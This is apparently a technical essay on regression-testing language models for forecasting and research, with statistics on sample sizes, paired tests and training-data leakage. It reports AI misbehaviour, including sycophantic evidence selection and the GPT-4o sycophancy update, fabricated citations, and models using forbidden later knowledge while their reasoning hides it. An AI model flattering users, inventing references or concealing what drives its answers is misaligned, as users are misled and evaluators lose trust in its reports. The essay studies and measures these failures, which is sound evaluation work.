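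A sycophantic assistant first asks each user whether they expect the scheme to work. In line with their beliefs, 60% say it will and 40% say it won't. The assistant then picks studies as if each user were right, so 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64% of users see a favourable one. The users' average belief is then 0.64 × 75% + 0.36 × 33% = 60%, the same as before, and it would also be 60% if the scheme worked. But a user who keeps saying that the scheme works might see eight favourable studies and two unfavourable ones, which would raise their belief from 60% to about 98%.

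Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover a rule governing sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as numbers that increase by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 showed them another set that obeyed the rule.

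When the sets came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When the chatbot chose sets that fitted their guess, 8.4% did, and with the chatbot's normal behaviour 5.9% did. Sets chosen to contradict the guess helped much less than random ones. With those, 14.1% of participants found the rule, which was not significantly better than with confirming sets. The normal chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. The confidence results are less reliable than the discovery rates, because 16% of participants in the random condition gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming condition.

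Number puzzles differ greatly from policy analysis, but the same mathematics applies to any report whose reader assumes that the evidence is a fair sample. Checking individual citations will not reveal that the sample is biased. A tester could request the same report twice, once as a user who hopes the scheme works and once as a user who hopes it doesn't, and compare the main findings and sources. The tone may reasonably differ, but an important unfavourable study should appear in both.

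### Models that stop accepting corrections

Training a model to resist users can make it ignore them when they are right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) counted how often four small downloadable models abandoned a right answer when the user merely suggested a wrong one, and how often the models corrected a wrong answer when given a note containing relevant evidence. They then trained the models to keep right answers under pressure.

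After this training, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned fewer of its right answers on a set of fact-checking questions (down 33 percentage points), but it also corrected fewer of its wrong answers when given evidence (down 54 points). The same model improved on both measures on questions about little-known people and things, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Training on both goals together helped but did not remove the conflict from every set of questions. Qwen3-8B had resisted pressure well from the start, and training against pressure made it give way more often on all four sets.

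Larger and newer models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted answers suggested by the user or by a source described as trustworthy. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of the source's, while Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%. A test of sycophancy alone would strongly favour Opus, but half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus must have rejected many correct ones. It may have been more confident in its original answers. Differences in confidence between models can't explain another result, though. When a single model was instructed to resist the user, with no mention of anyone else, it also trusted reliable sources less.

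Some apparent overcorrection may be reasonable. According to *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' correct corrections. But the simulated users offered no evidence and said they were unsure. A model that can't work out the answer itself has no way to tell whether such a suggestion is correct. Ma and colleagues' notes are a fairer test because they contain the evidence.

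For the same reason, a low rate of changed answers should be reported alongside the rate at which the model accepts sound corrections. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reduced the share of answers that a model changed under pressure from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Neither figure measures how often the model would accept a sound correction. When the answer is a probability, the right size of shift is often unknown, as it is for shifts in response to news. A smaller shift is therefore not automatically better, as *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out.

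A forecasting probe can avoid this difficulty by giving the agent the same evidence in two ways. In one version, the agent finds an official notice that the trade agreement's signing has moved to January. In the other, the user tells the agent about the notice and supplies the text. The agent's probability of a December signing should fall by the same amount in both. Ma and colleagues' models did not meet this standard even before the training. When the researchers presented the evidence as the user's own claim, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected dropped by 7 to 15 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

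## Turning a catalogue entry into a regression test

To turn a probe into a regression test, a developer first decides how large a drop in performance to accept from the current model to its replacement, then runs the probe on both.

A leaderboard, by contrast, is meant to rank many models by average score, which can rise while a particular error becomes more common. Suppose the old version of a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 850. The new version may have fixed 90 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses the term "negative flip" for a right answer that becomes wrong after an update. If most of the 40 negative flips now rely on invented quotations, an analyst may be worse off with the higher-scoring model.

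*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such hidden losses in text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. Over three updates, it made 81 comparisons between versions on altered inputs and flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Compressing a model into a smaller one caused the most regressions. For language models in regulated industries, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests drawn from core tasks and previously observed failures. Developers would rerun it whenever the model, the prompt, the search ranking or the document collection changes.

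### What to fix in advance

The example below turns the probe for irrelevant news into a regression test. Its quantities are invented.

| Choice | In the example |
|---|---|
| Items | 540 forecasting questions, each with a recent article that has no bearing on the outcome |
| Harness | One prompt, the same background documents, no live search, one effort setting |
| Number of runs | Ten forecasts with the article and ten without it |
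| Scoring rule | An item fails if the average forecast moves by more than 10 percentage points |
| Reference level | The current model fails 10% of items |
| Tolerated worsening | 5 percentage points |

The developer has to make these choices before seeing any results, because each one can turn a failed test into a passed one. The number of runs matters because forecasts can differ by chance. If a model's forecasts vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points, two single forecasts will differ by more than 10 points about 48% of the time, even if the article has no effect. Averages of ten forecasts will differ by that much about 2.5% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes the number of answers per question in its formula for the smallest difference a test can detect. But extra runs reduce only the noise within each item, so ten runs of 50 items are no substitute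 for 500 items.

A change in the scoring rule can look like a change in the model. In February 2026 FutureSearch reported that Claude Opus 4.6 took 461 seconds per research task at high effort. Six days later it reported 183 seconds. The model was the same, but the company had switched from measuring elapsed time to estimating it from the number of steps. Readers can tell that the model had not become faster only because FutureSearch disclosed the switch.

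The reference score can also change. *More reasoning tokens helps Claude, but not GPT or Gemini* (Mühlbacher, 2026) lists a score of 53.1% for Opus 4.6 at low effort on Deep Research Bench, but FutureSearch listed the same configuration at 51.4% in June. Mühlbacher does not explain the difference. One possible cause is the search tool. The stored pages stay the same, but their order depends on a live Google search, and a language model writes new excerpts from them for each query. A developer should therefore rerun the old model alongside the new one instead of relying on an old score.

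### Regressions between versions

Naser's audit of references written from memory includes two pairs of successive models. The share of references counted as fabricated rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5, but fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini.

Both changes are smaller under the looser rule, which accepts imperfect database matches as real papers. Haiku's rate then rises from 19.2% to 22.8%, and the rate for OpenAI's model falls from 16.7% to 9.3%. If a developer allowed the rate to worsen by up to 5 points, Haiku 4.5 would fail under the strict rule and pass under the looser one.

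OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fabricated a smaller share of its references than its predecessor did, but it also gave fewer references, 3,555 compared with 7,824 for the same prompts. Under the looser rule, the number of real papers fell from 6,519 to 3,224. A test that measured only the share of fabrications would show a clear improvement, even though a user looking for literature would get about half as many real papers.

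Naser cannot say why Haiku got worse. Its developer, Anthropic, may have changed the training data or made the model cautious, but not about references. Naser also suggests that Anthropic may not have tested citations during development, in which case it would not have noticed the change.

The drop on Deep Research Bench is harder to interpret. The table gives scores by effort setting, with the average cost and time per task.

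| Effort | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.514 ($0.24, 73 s) | 0.493 ($0.24, 118 s) |
| Medium | 0.532 ($0.36, 119 s) | 0.474 ($0.29, 106 s) |
| High | 0.553 ($0.53, 183 s) | 0.502 ($0.35, 121 s) |

Opus 4.8 scored lower than Opus 4.6 at every setting, but the two models don't do the same amount of work at "high", where Opus 4.8 cost a third less per task. A fairer comparison is between Opus 4.8 at high effort and Opus 4.6 at medium effort, which cost about the same. This reduces the gap from 0.051 to 0.030, so the difference in effort might explain about two-fifths of the original gap. Anthropic also offers two higher settings for Opus 4.8 and recommends the first, "extra", for difficult tasks, but the leaderboard has no results for either.

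More effort might not close the rest of the gap. Opus 4.8 did worse at medium effort than at low, and Mühlbacher found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored one or two points lower with more effort. Differences that small may be due to chance, since Opus 4.6's score at low effort changed by 1.7 points between February and June.

Chance could account for much of the larger gap too. With 169 tasks scored between 0 and 1, the standard error of the difference between two models could be as high as 0.054 without a task-by-task comparison. FutureSearch publishes such comparisons for its forecasting benchmark but not for this one. The average also does not show what Opus 4.8 did worse, because the scoring rule varies by type of task. According to Epoch AI, some tasks reward finding every correct item, others penalise wrong ones, and others accept only a single right answer.

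Anthropic, however, reports in its documentation for Opus 4.8 that the model beat Opus 4.7 on nearly all evaluations, including agentic search. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, also found gains over Opus 4.7 on several benchmarks, with a roughly unchanged hallucination rate. These results don't directly contradict the leaderboard, because it has no entry for Opus 4.7 and any loss could have begun with that version. The evidence does not establish a regression, but it justifies a closer look at Opus 4.8 before using it for web research.

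### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented regression in a consumer product is a case of sycophancy. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

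OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term user feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in A/B tests, which give it to a small share of users and compare their reactions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. Managers had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results, and they released the update.

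No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk, had researchers working on related problems, and discouraged the behaviour in its published guidelines for models. In effect, it had catalogued the failure but had no regression test for it. The A/B tests could not substitute for one, because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing each change separately would therefore not have been enough, and the developer has to run the tests on the final combined version.

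OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try new versions before release. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes, arranged independent verification, or disclosed the benchmarks a model must pass.

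OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected a subtle change, and the model kept its name. An outside organisation that ran its tests only when a new model appeared would therefore have had no reason to run them that weekend. Anyone who relies on a hosted model should also run the most important tests on a schedule.

### How many items a test needs

Suppose a new model's true failure rate on the irrelevant-news test is 15%, compared with 10% for the old one. Chance will make both measured rates differ from the true ones, so the developer has to limit two kinds of mistake. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, here 5%. The power is the chance of detecting a real rise of a given size, here 80%. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, each set needs about

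n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

items, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The values z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a one-sided 5% level and 80% power. The calculation is 6.18 × (0.09 + 0.1275)/0.0025, or about 540 items per model.

With only 100 items per model, the test would detect the same rise about 28% of the time. Detecting a smaller rise, from 10% to 12%, requires about 3,000 items per model, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of items needed.

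The formula assumes that items are independent, but references in the same report are not, since an assistant that invents one may well invent several. In the catalogue entry for fabricated citations, the current version invented 12 of 2,000 references across 100 reports. If the new version invents 24, an increase this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the references were independent. With a correlation of 0.1 between references in the same report, the 2,000 references are equivalent to about 690 independent ones, and the probability rises to about 12%. Because of this correlation, adding more reports would improve the test more than using longer ones.

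A test run with no failures only puts an upper limit on a model's failure rate, and that limit depends on the number of items. A model that fails 1% of the time will still pass 300 independent items in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so zero failures in 300 rules out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% confidence, but not lower rates. In tests by Rao and colleagues, Gemini's research agent cited about 113 web addresses per report, so a 1% rate would average about one invented address per report. Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a failure.

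### Running twenty tests

Suppose a catalogue has twenty entries, each with an independent test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. A new model that is as good as the old one would still have a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, chance of failing at least one test. A developer who blocked every model that failed a test would therefore reject most models that were as good as the old one.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each test must reach the 0.25% level. This raises z_α to 2.807 and the number of items needed for each test to about 1,160 per model. Making the threshold stricter without adding items would be a mistake, because the chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with 540 items would drop from 80% to about 38%.

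Retesting can reduce the number of items the developer has to run. The developer runs each test at the 5% level and repeats any failed test on new items at the same level. The probability of a false alarm in both rounds is then 0.25% per test. Each round needs about 730 items to keep an 80% chance that a real regression fails both. If a model has no regressions, most tests usually need only the first round, but the developer has to keep a second set of unused items for every test.

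The same problem affects rankings. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the scores of nine language models on a standard knowledge benchmark. Three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not statistically significant after correction for the 36 possible comparisons. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a method for comparing several models at once that also allows for related questions. It would suit a developer choosing between several possible replacements.

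### Comparing the same items

Both versions should answer the same items, because with separate sets one version may get more of the hard ones. With a shared set, the developer can count only the items that one version passes and the other fails. If nothing has changed, new failures and new passes should be about equally common.

Suppose the failure rate rises from 10% to 15% because 7.5% of items change from pass to fail and 2.5% change from fail to pass. The versions then disagree on 10% of items. Let *d* be this share and δ the rise in the failure rate. The number of items required is about

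n = (z_α + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

which gives 240, compared with 540 for separate sets. On average, 18 of the 240 items would get worse and 6 would get better. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This comparison is called McNemar's test. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied it to 40 pairs of models and found a median gain in efficiency of 2.15 times over the unpaired method, close to the gain in this example.

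The saving depends on the versions tending to fail the same items. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on 22% of items, and the formula would again give about 540.

Pairing also works for continuous scores. On BTF-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.132 (95% interval 0.125 to 0.139) and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 0.141 (0.134 to 0.148). Although the intervals overlap, FutureSearch compared the two models question by question and found that the difference of 0.009 in Opus's favour was significant at the 0.1% level.

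### Showing that a model is no worse

A finding of "no significant difference" between a new version and the old one may only mean that the test was too small, but developers sometimes treat it as a pass. Under this standard, the easiest way to pass is to run fewer items. Suppose the old version fails 10 of 100 items and the new one fails 16 of another 100. The rise is not significant (p ≈ 0.10), yet the data are compatible with an increase of almost 14 points.

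In a stricter test, the developer must show that the new version's failure rate has not risen by more than a tolerated amount. The developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change in the failure rate, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, and compares it with the tolerance. The results below assume a tolerance of 5 percentage points.

| Interval for the change | Conclusion |
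|---|---|
| −3 to +4 points | No worse than the tolerance allows |
| +1 to +4 points | Worse, but within the tolerance |
| −2 to +9 points | Undecided; run more items |
| +6 to +12 points | Worse than the tolerance allows |

Under this rule, a small test usually ends undecided and the model does not pass. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of shared items required if the two versions are in fact equally good:

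n = (z_α + z_β)² × d / m²

Here *m* is the tolerated worsening and *d* is again the share of items on which the versions disagree. With *d* at 10%, a tolerance of 5 points requires about 250 items, and a tolerance of 2 points about 1,550. If the new version is really one point worse, showing that it is within 5 points requires about 390 items. The paper uses the formula to show that two models are equivalent in both directions, but its power there is only about 60%, not the intended 80%. The formula does give 80% power for the one-sided comparison in a regression test.

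Losses small enough to pass the test can also add up. If the failure rate rises by four percentage points in each of four successive versions, all four could pass even though the total rise is 16 points. The developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed version that users found acceptable, or at least keep a running total of the changes.

### One gate or a profile of tasks

A developer can use the results as a gate, rejecting any model that fails a required test, or as a profile of which tasks each model may do. With a profile, an assistant that invents references might still be used to give probabilities, and Opus 4.6 might remain the web researcher while a newer model takes over forecasting. A gate is easier to enforce, and with one OpenAI would have had to deal with a failed sycophancy test before release. But a gate can also deny users a model that is better at most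 of their work.

*When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) gives evidence on how well a profile works. Its stress tests, published in September 2026, use simple forecasting programs instead of successive language models. One program estimates a probability from how often a data series rose over similar past periods. Another imitates a multi-agent forecaster by combining five forecasts based on different evidence. The table gives their Brier scores on October 2025 ForecastBench questions from the larger sources.

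| Source (number of questions) | Past patterns | Combined forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED, armed conflict (200) | 0.111 | 0.154 |
| FRED, US economic data (196) | 0.229 | 0.256 |
| Wikipedia (192) | 0.182 | 0.201 |
| DBnomics, economic data (190) | 0.247 | 0.233 |
| Yahoo Finance, share prices (192) | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Polymarket (70) | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| All sources (1,077) | 0.188 | 0.201 |

A gate based on overall accuracy would favour the first program and might reject the second, even though the second did better on DBnomics and Polymarket. A profile would assign each source to the program that did best on it.

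Picking the best method for each source in advance turned out to be difficult. Wang made these choices from several methods using 2024 questions, then applied them to the 2025 questions. The resulting Brier score was 0.195, worse than the 0.188 from using past patterns for every source. The methods that did best on DBnomics and Yahoo Finance in 2024 did poorly in 2025. Even the best possible choices, made with the 2025 answers, would have scored 0.184, only slightly better than past patterns alone.

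Wang's own method assigns questions by their features, such as whether a question has a long data series or an informative market price. It scored 0.185 on the October questions. Over 16 sets of questions, however, the fixed version averaged 0.187 and past patterns averaged 0.184. Updating the rule before each set with results from earlier sets also gave 0.184. A profile can therefore go out of date even if the models do not change, and an elaborate profile may do no better than a simple rule.

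Profiles also need more data. Testing twenty failures on each of ten kinds of task means 200 tests, and about ten would fail by chance at the 5% level. Several of Wang's smaller sources have far too few questions for this, including Metaculus with 11. A developer would do better to use a few broad categories, such as short-term economic forecasts and referenced reports, and to set separate permissions only where the test shows a large difference. A gate works better for failures that make any report misleading, such as invented quotations.

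### Epistemic virtue evaluations

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes "epistemic virtue evals" in *Design Sketches* (2025). These would be a public set of tests for qualities that make an AI system trustworthy as a source, including calibration, clarity, precision, and freedom from bias, sycophancy and manipulation. Forethought wants regular leaderboards that journalists can use, so that developers have a reason to improve on these qualities. *Design Sketches* describes a design and reports no results.

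Several of the tests involve swapping one detail and checking whether the answer changes. To test whether a model favours its developer, for instance, a tester would present the same dispute twice with the company names swapped. A sycophancy test would swap the user's apparent views in the same way. A clarity test would deduct points for hedging that hides what the model is committed to.

The most demanding proposal is a "pedantic mode", in which a model tries to avoid any statement that a reader could take to be false. A program would list every claim that a careful reader could take the answer to be making, then check each against sources. This could catch a report whose sentences are all literally true but whose wording suggests something false, though errors by the checking model would affect the results.

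Forethought proposes a leaderboard, but a developer could turn any of these evaluations into a regression test by setting a reference level and deciding how much worse a new model may score. Forethought also suggests changing the evaluation methods from time to time, so that developers cannot train their models to score well without making them more trustworthy. This makes regression testing harder, because a new score cannot be compared with an old one if the method and the model change at the same time. The developer can solve this by running every new set of items on both the old and new models, which requires continued access to the old one.

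## Which tests can be run soon after a model's release

Some regression tests give results on the day a model is released, but others require waiting for events to settle the questions. The table sorts the tests by how long the wait is.

| Test | What settles it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, paraphrase and anchoring checks | The model's own answers | Hours |
| Paired prompts that change the user's opinion or the news | The model's own answers | Hours |
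| Citation checks | Databases, web archives and the cited pages | Hours, plus a day or two for references that a person has to look up |
| Forecasts about a simulated world | The rest of the simulation | Hours |
| Pastcasting | Outcomes already on record | Hours or days, if the questions are newer than the model's training data |
| Live rounds of short questions | Future events | Weeks |
| Live tournament seasons | Future events | Months |

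The tests in the first two rows don't require known outcomes, so a developer can ask about events that are still undecided. As with anchoring, such questions also prevent a model from passing by remembering the answer.

The shortest live tests take weeks. The FutureX benchmark issues questions weekly, and *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* reports that its organisers release results about two weeks after they receive the forecasts. Metaculus starts a small tournament called MiniBench every two weeks. A full season takes months and contains only a few hundred questions, as FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) points out. The news, questions and rival bots also change each season, so nobody can rerun last season with a new model.

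*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests models with questions about a computer strategy game, so developers don't have to wait for real events. The model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, whether a civilisation's treasury will exceed some amount at turn 150. The computer then plays on and scores the forecast. Developers can generate new games for every new model, so a model can't rely on old answers in its training data. However, the rank correlation between models' scores on the game and on ForecastBench's real questions was only 0.43 across 30 models, so a model that is well calibrated on the game could still be overconfident about real events such as elections.

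### Why calibration and recency tests expire

A calibration test needs events whose outcomes are known to the tester but absent from the model's training data. Developers train each new model on more recent text, which makes some of these events unusable. Liptay and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7, which has a training cutoff of January 2026, appeared to use knowledge of later events to answer BTF-2's questions from October 2025. They do not explain how they detected this or how much it helped the model, but they compared only models with cutoffs before October 2025. Their benchmark was therefore already out of date for one model when they published it in April 2026.

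Tests of how models react to news go out of date for the same reason. Suppose a test supplies articles from October 2025 about a threatened strike. A newer model's training data may include news from January 2026 that the union settled, in which case the model's calm response to the articles would look like good judgement.

Partial knowledge of an outcome is enough to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leak as a pull on the forecast. If *h* is the honest forecast, *y* the outcome and *w* the strength of the pull, the model states

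p = (1 − w)h + wy

and its squared error is (1 − w)² times the honest one. A model that would honestly give 40% to an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.36. If leaked knowledge pulls it halfway to the truth, it gives 70% and scores 0.09. Half the pull removes three-quarters of the error, and nobody would find a forecast of 70% suspicious.

Zhang and Stadie also trained two copies of a model on documents that differed only in whether they stated the outcomes. One document per question that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 on BTF-3 is also about 0.01. The experiment covered one base model and questions on which it had been uncertain, so the effect may differ for other models and questions.

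In a regression test, contamination usually favours the new model, because that model tends to have the later training cutoff. The contamination can then hide a real regression.

Choosing safe questions is difficult because cutoff dates are unreliable. For GLM-5.3, *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists a developer-stated cutoff of January 2026, Wang and colleagues estimate late 2025, and FutureSearch, which found no published date, measured July 2025. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) argues that only the release date strictly limits what a model can know, but that a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff may be enough in practice.

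Under the strict rule, no resolved question is safe to use in a model's first week, so pastcasting takes as long as a live tournament. Allowing questions about events after a buffer period following the model's cutoff adds few questions. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both came out in September 2026, with cutoffs in April and June respectively. A three-month buffer leaves about a month of events for Astra and none for Opus 5.5.

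FABench has no buffer, since its forecast date of 1 July falls directly after Opus 5.5's cutoff. Wang and colleagues conclude that no model seems to know the outcomes, because the best score without search was only 55.0 on the Brier Index, 5 points above the score for always answering 0.5. But the best score came from Opus 5.5, which has the latest stated cutoff of the models tested. Its lead could come from legitimate knowledge of recent events or from a slight leak of the outcomes.

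### Instructions to forget

Testers could reuse old questions if models ignored later events when told to. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and about 470 Metaculus questions. Without this instruction, the models did much better on questions that resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones. Telling them to use no information from after 1 January 2023 closed only 48% of the gap.

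One comparison suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a better Brier score than GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024 (0.136 against 0.204). On questions newer than both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21).

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a Bank of Russia working paper, offers a quick way to check whether a particular model obeys an instruction not to use knowledge from after a given date. The test gives the model the current US interest rate, growth and inflation, and asks it to forecast one of them a year ahead. One prompt gives the real date of the figures, such as 15 May 2005, and another presents the same figures as if they came from early 2030. Both prompts tell the model not to use any knowledge from after 15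 May 2002, apart from the figures supplied.

A model that follows the restriction uses the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should follow the same distribution. If they differ, the model is probably using information about 2005 and later years. In a second version of the test, the forbidden period starts on the real forecast date. A difference can then also come from legitimate background knowledge of 2005, which the model would lack when forecasting the real future.

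Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, all released in 2025, on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, collecting 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models failed both tests. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given the real date, the models treated these figures as the start of a recession and made lower forecasts than with the 2030 date. DeepSeek's explanations often contained no sign of later knowledge, and in those cases only the comparison between dates revealed the problem.

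The test is useful in the first week because a failure is a good reason not to trust the model's scores on old questions. But a failure doesn't prove that the model used forbidden knowledge. The model may react to the date itself, as Qwen3 did when its growth forecasts varied with the month, or mistake the forecast date for the cutoff. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by moving the fake date as far as 2035, which usually changed the forecasts less than switching from the real date to a fake one. Passing wouldn't prove that the model obeyed either, because it could use forbidden knowledge equally under both dates.

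### Leaks through the questions and the search tool

Even a model that has not seen the answers in training can deduce some of them from the test itself. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out the answer to a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can have resolved by 2025 only if the answer is "no". At least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. The remedy is to use only questions that would have resolved by the test date whatever the outcome.

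Search engines leak later information in less obvious ways. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to pages from before 2020, Google returned pages about American politics, although the date gained that association only in 2021. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tests this on almost 400 resolved questions. For 71% of them on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after the date limit. Forecasts based on pages without leaks had a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.10 for those based on pages with strong leaks.

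Screening reduces leaks but does not remove them all. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 1.37% still stated a later fact. BTF-2's agents see 50 to 300 search excerpts per question. At that leak rate, an agent that sees 50 excerpts has about an even chance of meeting at least one leak, if leaks are independent. Many of the leaked facts will be irrelevant to the question, so the effect on scores may be small.

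### BTF-3's checks on Claude Opus 5

Claude Opus 5's cutoff falls in the same period as the BTF-3 questions, so its training data might include some of the outcomes. FutureSearch ran four checks for this before publishing the model's score.

The recall probes were five questions about May 2026 and one about the winner of April's Masters golf tournament, and Opus failed all six. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Leaving aside lucky guesses, a model that knew 40% of such outcomes would still miss all five May questions about 8% of the time. A model that can't name a winner may also have learned enough to shift its forecast.

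FutureSearch tested the timing gradients by comparing Opus's lead over other models on earlier and later questions. If Opus had learned outcomes during training, its lead should be largest on questions asked or resolved closest to its training period. Instead, the lead was flat or slightly larger for later question dates, and smaller for questions resolving within days of the cutoff than for those resolving six weeks later.

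Zhang and Stadie prove that comparing a model's scores on earlier and later questions cannot by itself show whether outcomes leaked. A model knows more about the period near its cutoff, which can improve its scores on earlier questions just as a leak would. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale. Similar scores on early and late questions don't prove that there was no leak either, because other differences between the questions can cancel its effect.

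FutureSearch's version is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison because all the models answered the same questions. But the other models' cutoffs are up to eleven months earlier, so their background knowledge faded at different times. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with a clean one whose knowledge fades in the same way, or looking for a sudden jump in accuracy at the cutoff. They found one such jump, of 0.078, for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, though the estimate uses only 60 questions from before that date.

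The confidence audit checked for suspiciously certain forecasts. Opus made fewer forecasts with at least 98% certainty than most of the other models, and it was never nearly certain and right on a question where all the others disagreed. This is good evidence against memorised answers, but the audit would not detect a partial leak that moved a forecast from 40% to 70%.

In the trace audit, FutureSearch examined the questions on which Opus beat the other models by the widest margins. Every source that mattered to Opus's reasoning dated from before the question and was available to all the models. A sample of its search queries contained no terms that became relevant only later. Most of these wins were sceptical forecasts that something would not happen by a deadline, which FutureSearch takes as a sign of research skill. However, a model that had already learned that the event did not happen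 would also seem sceptical.

Reasoning that doesn't mention forbidden events is weak evidence that a model isn't using its knowledge of them. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 98.8% of the reasoning models' explanations didn't mention such events, yet those models kept a larger advantage on questions from before their cutoffs than the other models did (0.097 compared with 0.067).

FutureSearch found no leaked outcomes but concedes that it can't rule out a benefit from more recent knowledge. Opus 5's training data covers the news of spring 2026 better than its rivals' does, which can help it search for the right things even if the data contains no outcomes. This helps users who ask about current events soon after the release, but the advantage will fade as the model ages, and a developer could mistake it for better judgement.

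### What the tests cost

The BTF-2 agents cost from $0.14 per forecast for Grok 4.20 to $0.55 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each forecast took five to six minutes. Forecasting all 1,417 questions therefore cost about $200 to $780, depending on the model. The forecasts would take more than five days if run one after another, but less than three hours with 50 running at once.

Newer models cost more to test. FutureSearch estimates that a BTF-3 forecast costs about $1 and a full run about $2,000, based on the 1,907 questions the benchmark then had. The newest models at maximum effort cost over $3 per forecast, which brings the same run to more than $6,000. With the present 2,386 questions, a full run would cost over $7,000.

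Repeated forecasts add to the expense. The irrelevant-news test described earlier needs 10,800 forecasts, twenty for each of 540 questions. They would cost about $1,500 to $5,900 per model at the BTF-2 agents' prices. The true cost should be lower because the test supplies the documents, which avoids most of the searching. Screening web pages for later information is cheaper. Wang and colleagues kept the cost to about $1,200 across all their runs, partly by storing each decision and reusing it for every model.

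Using a cheaper harness can change a model's score. GPT-5.5's score on BTF-3 improved by 0.009 when FutureSearch ran it in OpenAI's own agent software, at about four times the cost. The equivalent change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8's score at high effort.

### An illustrative first week

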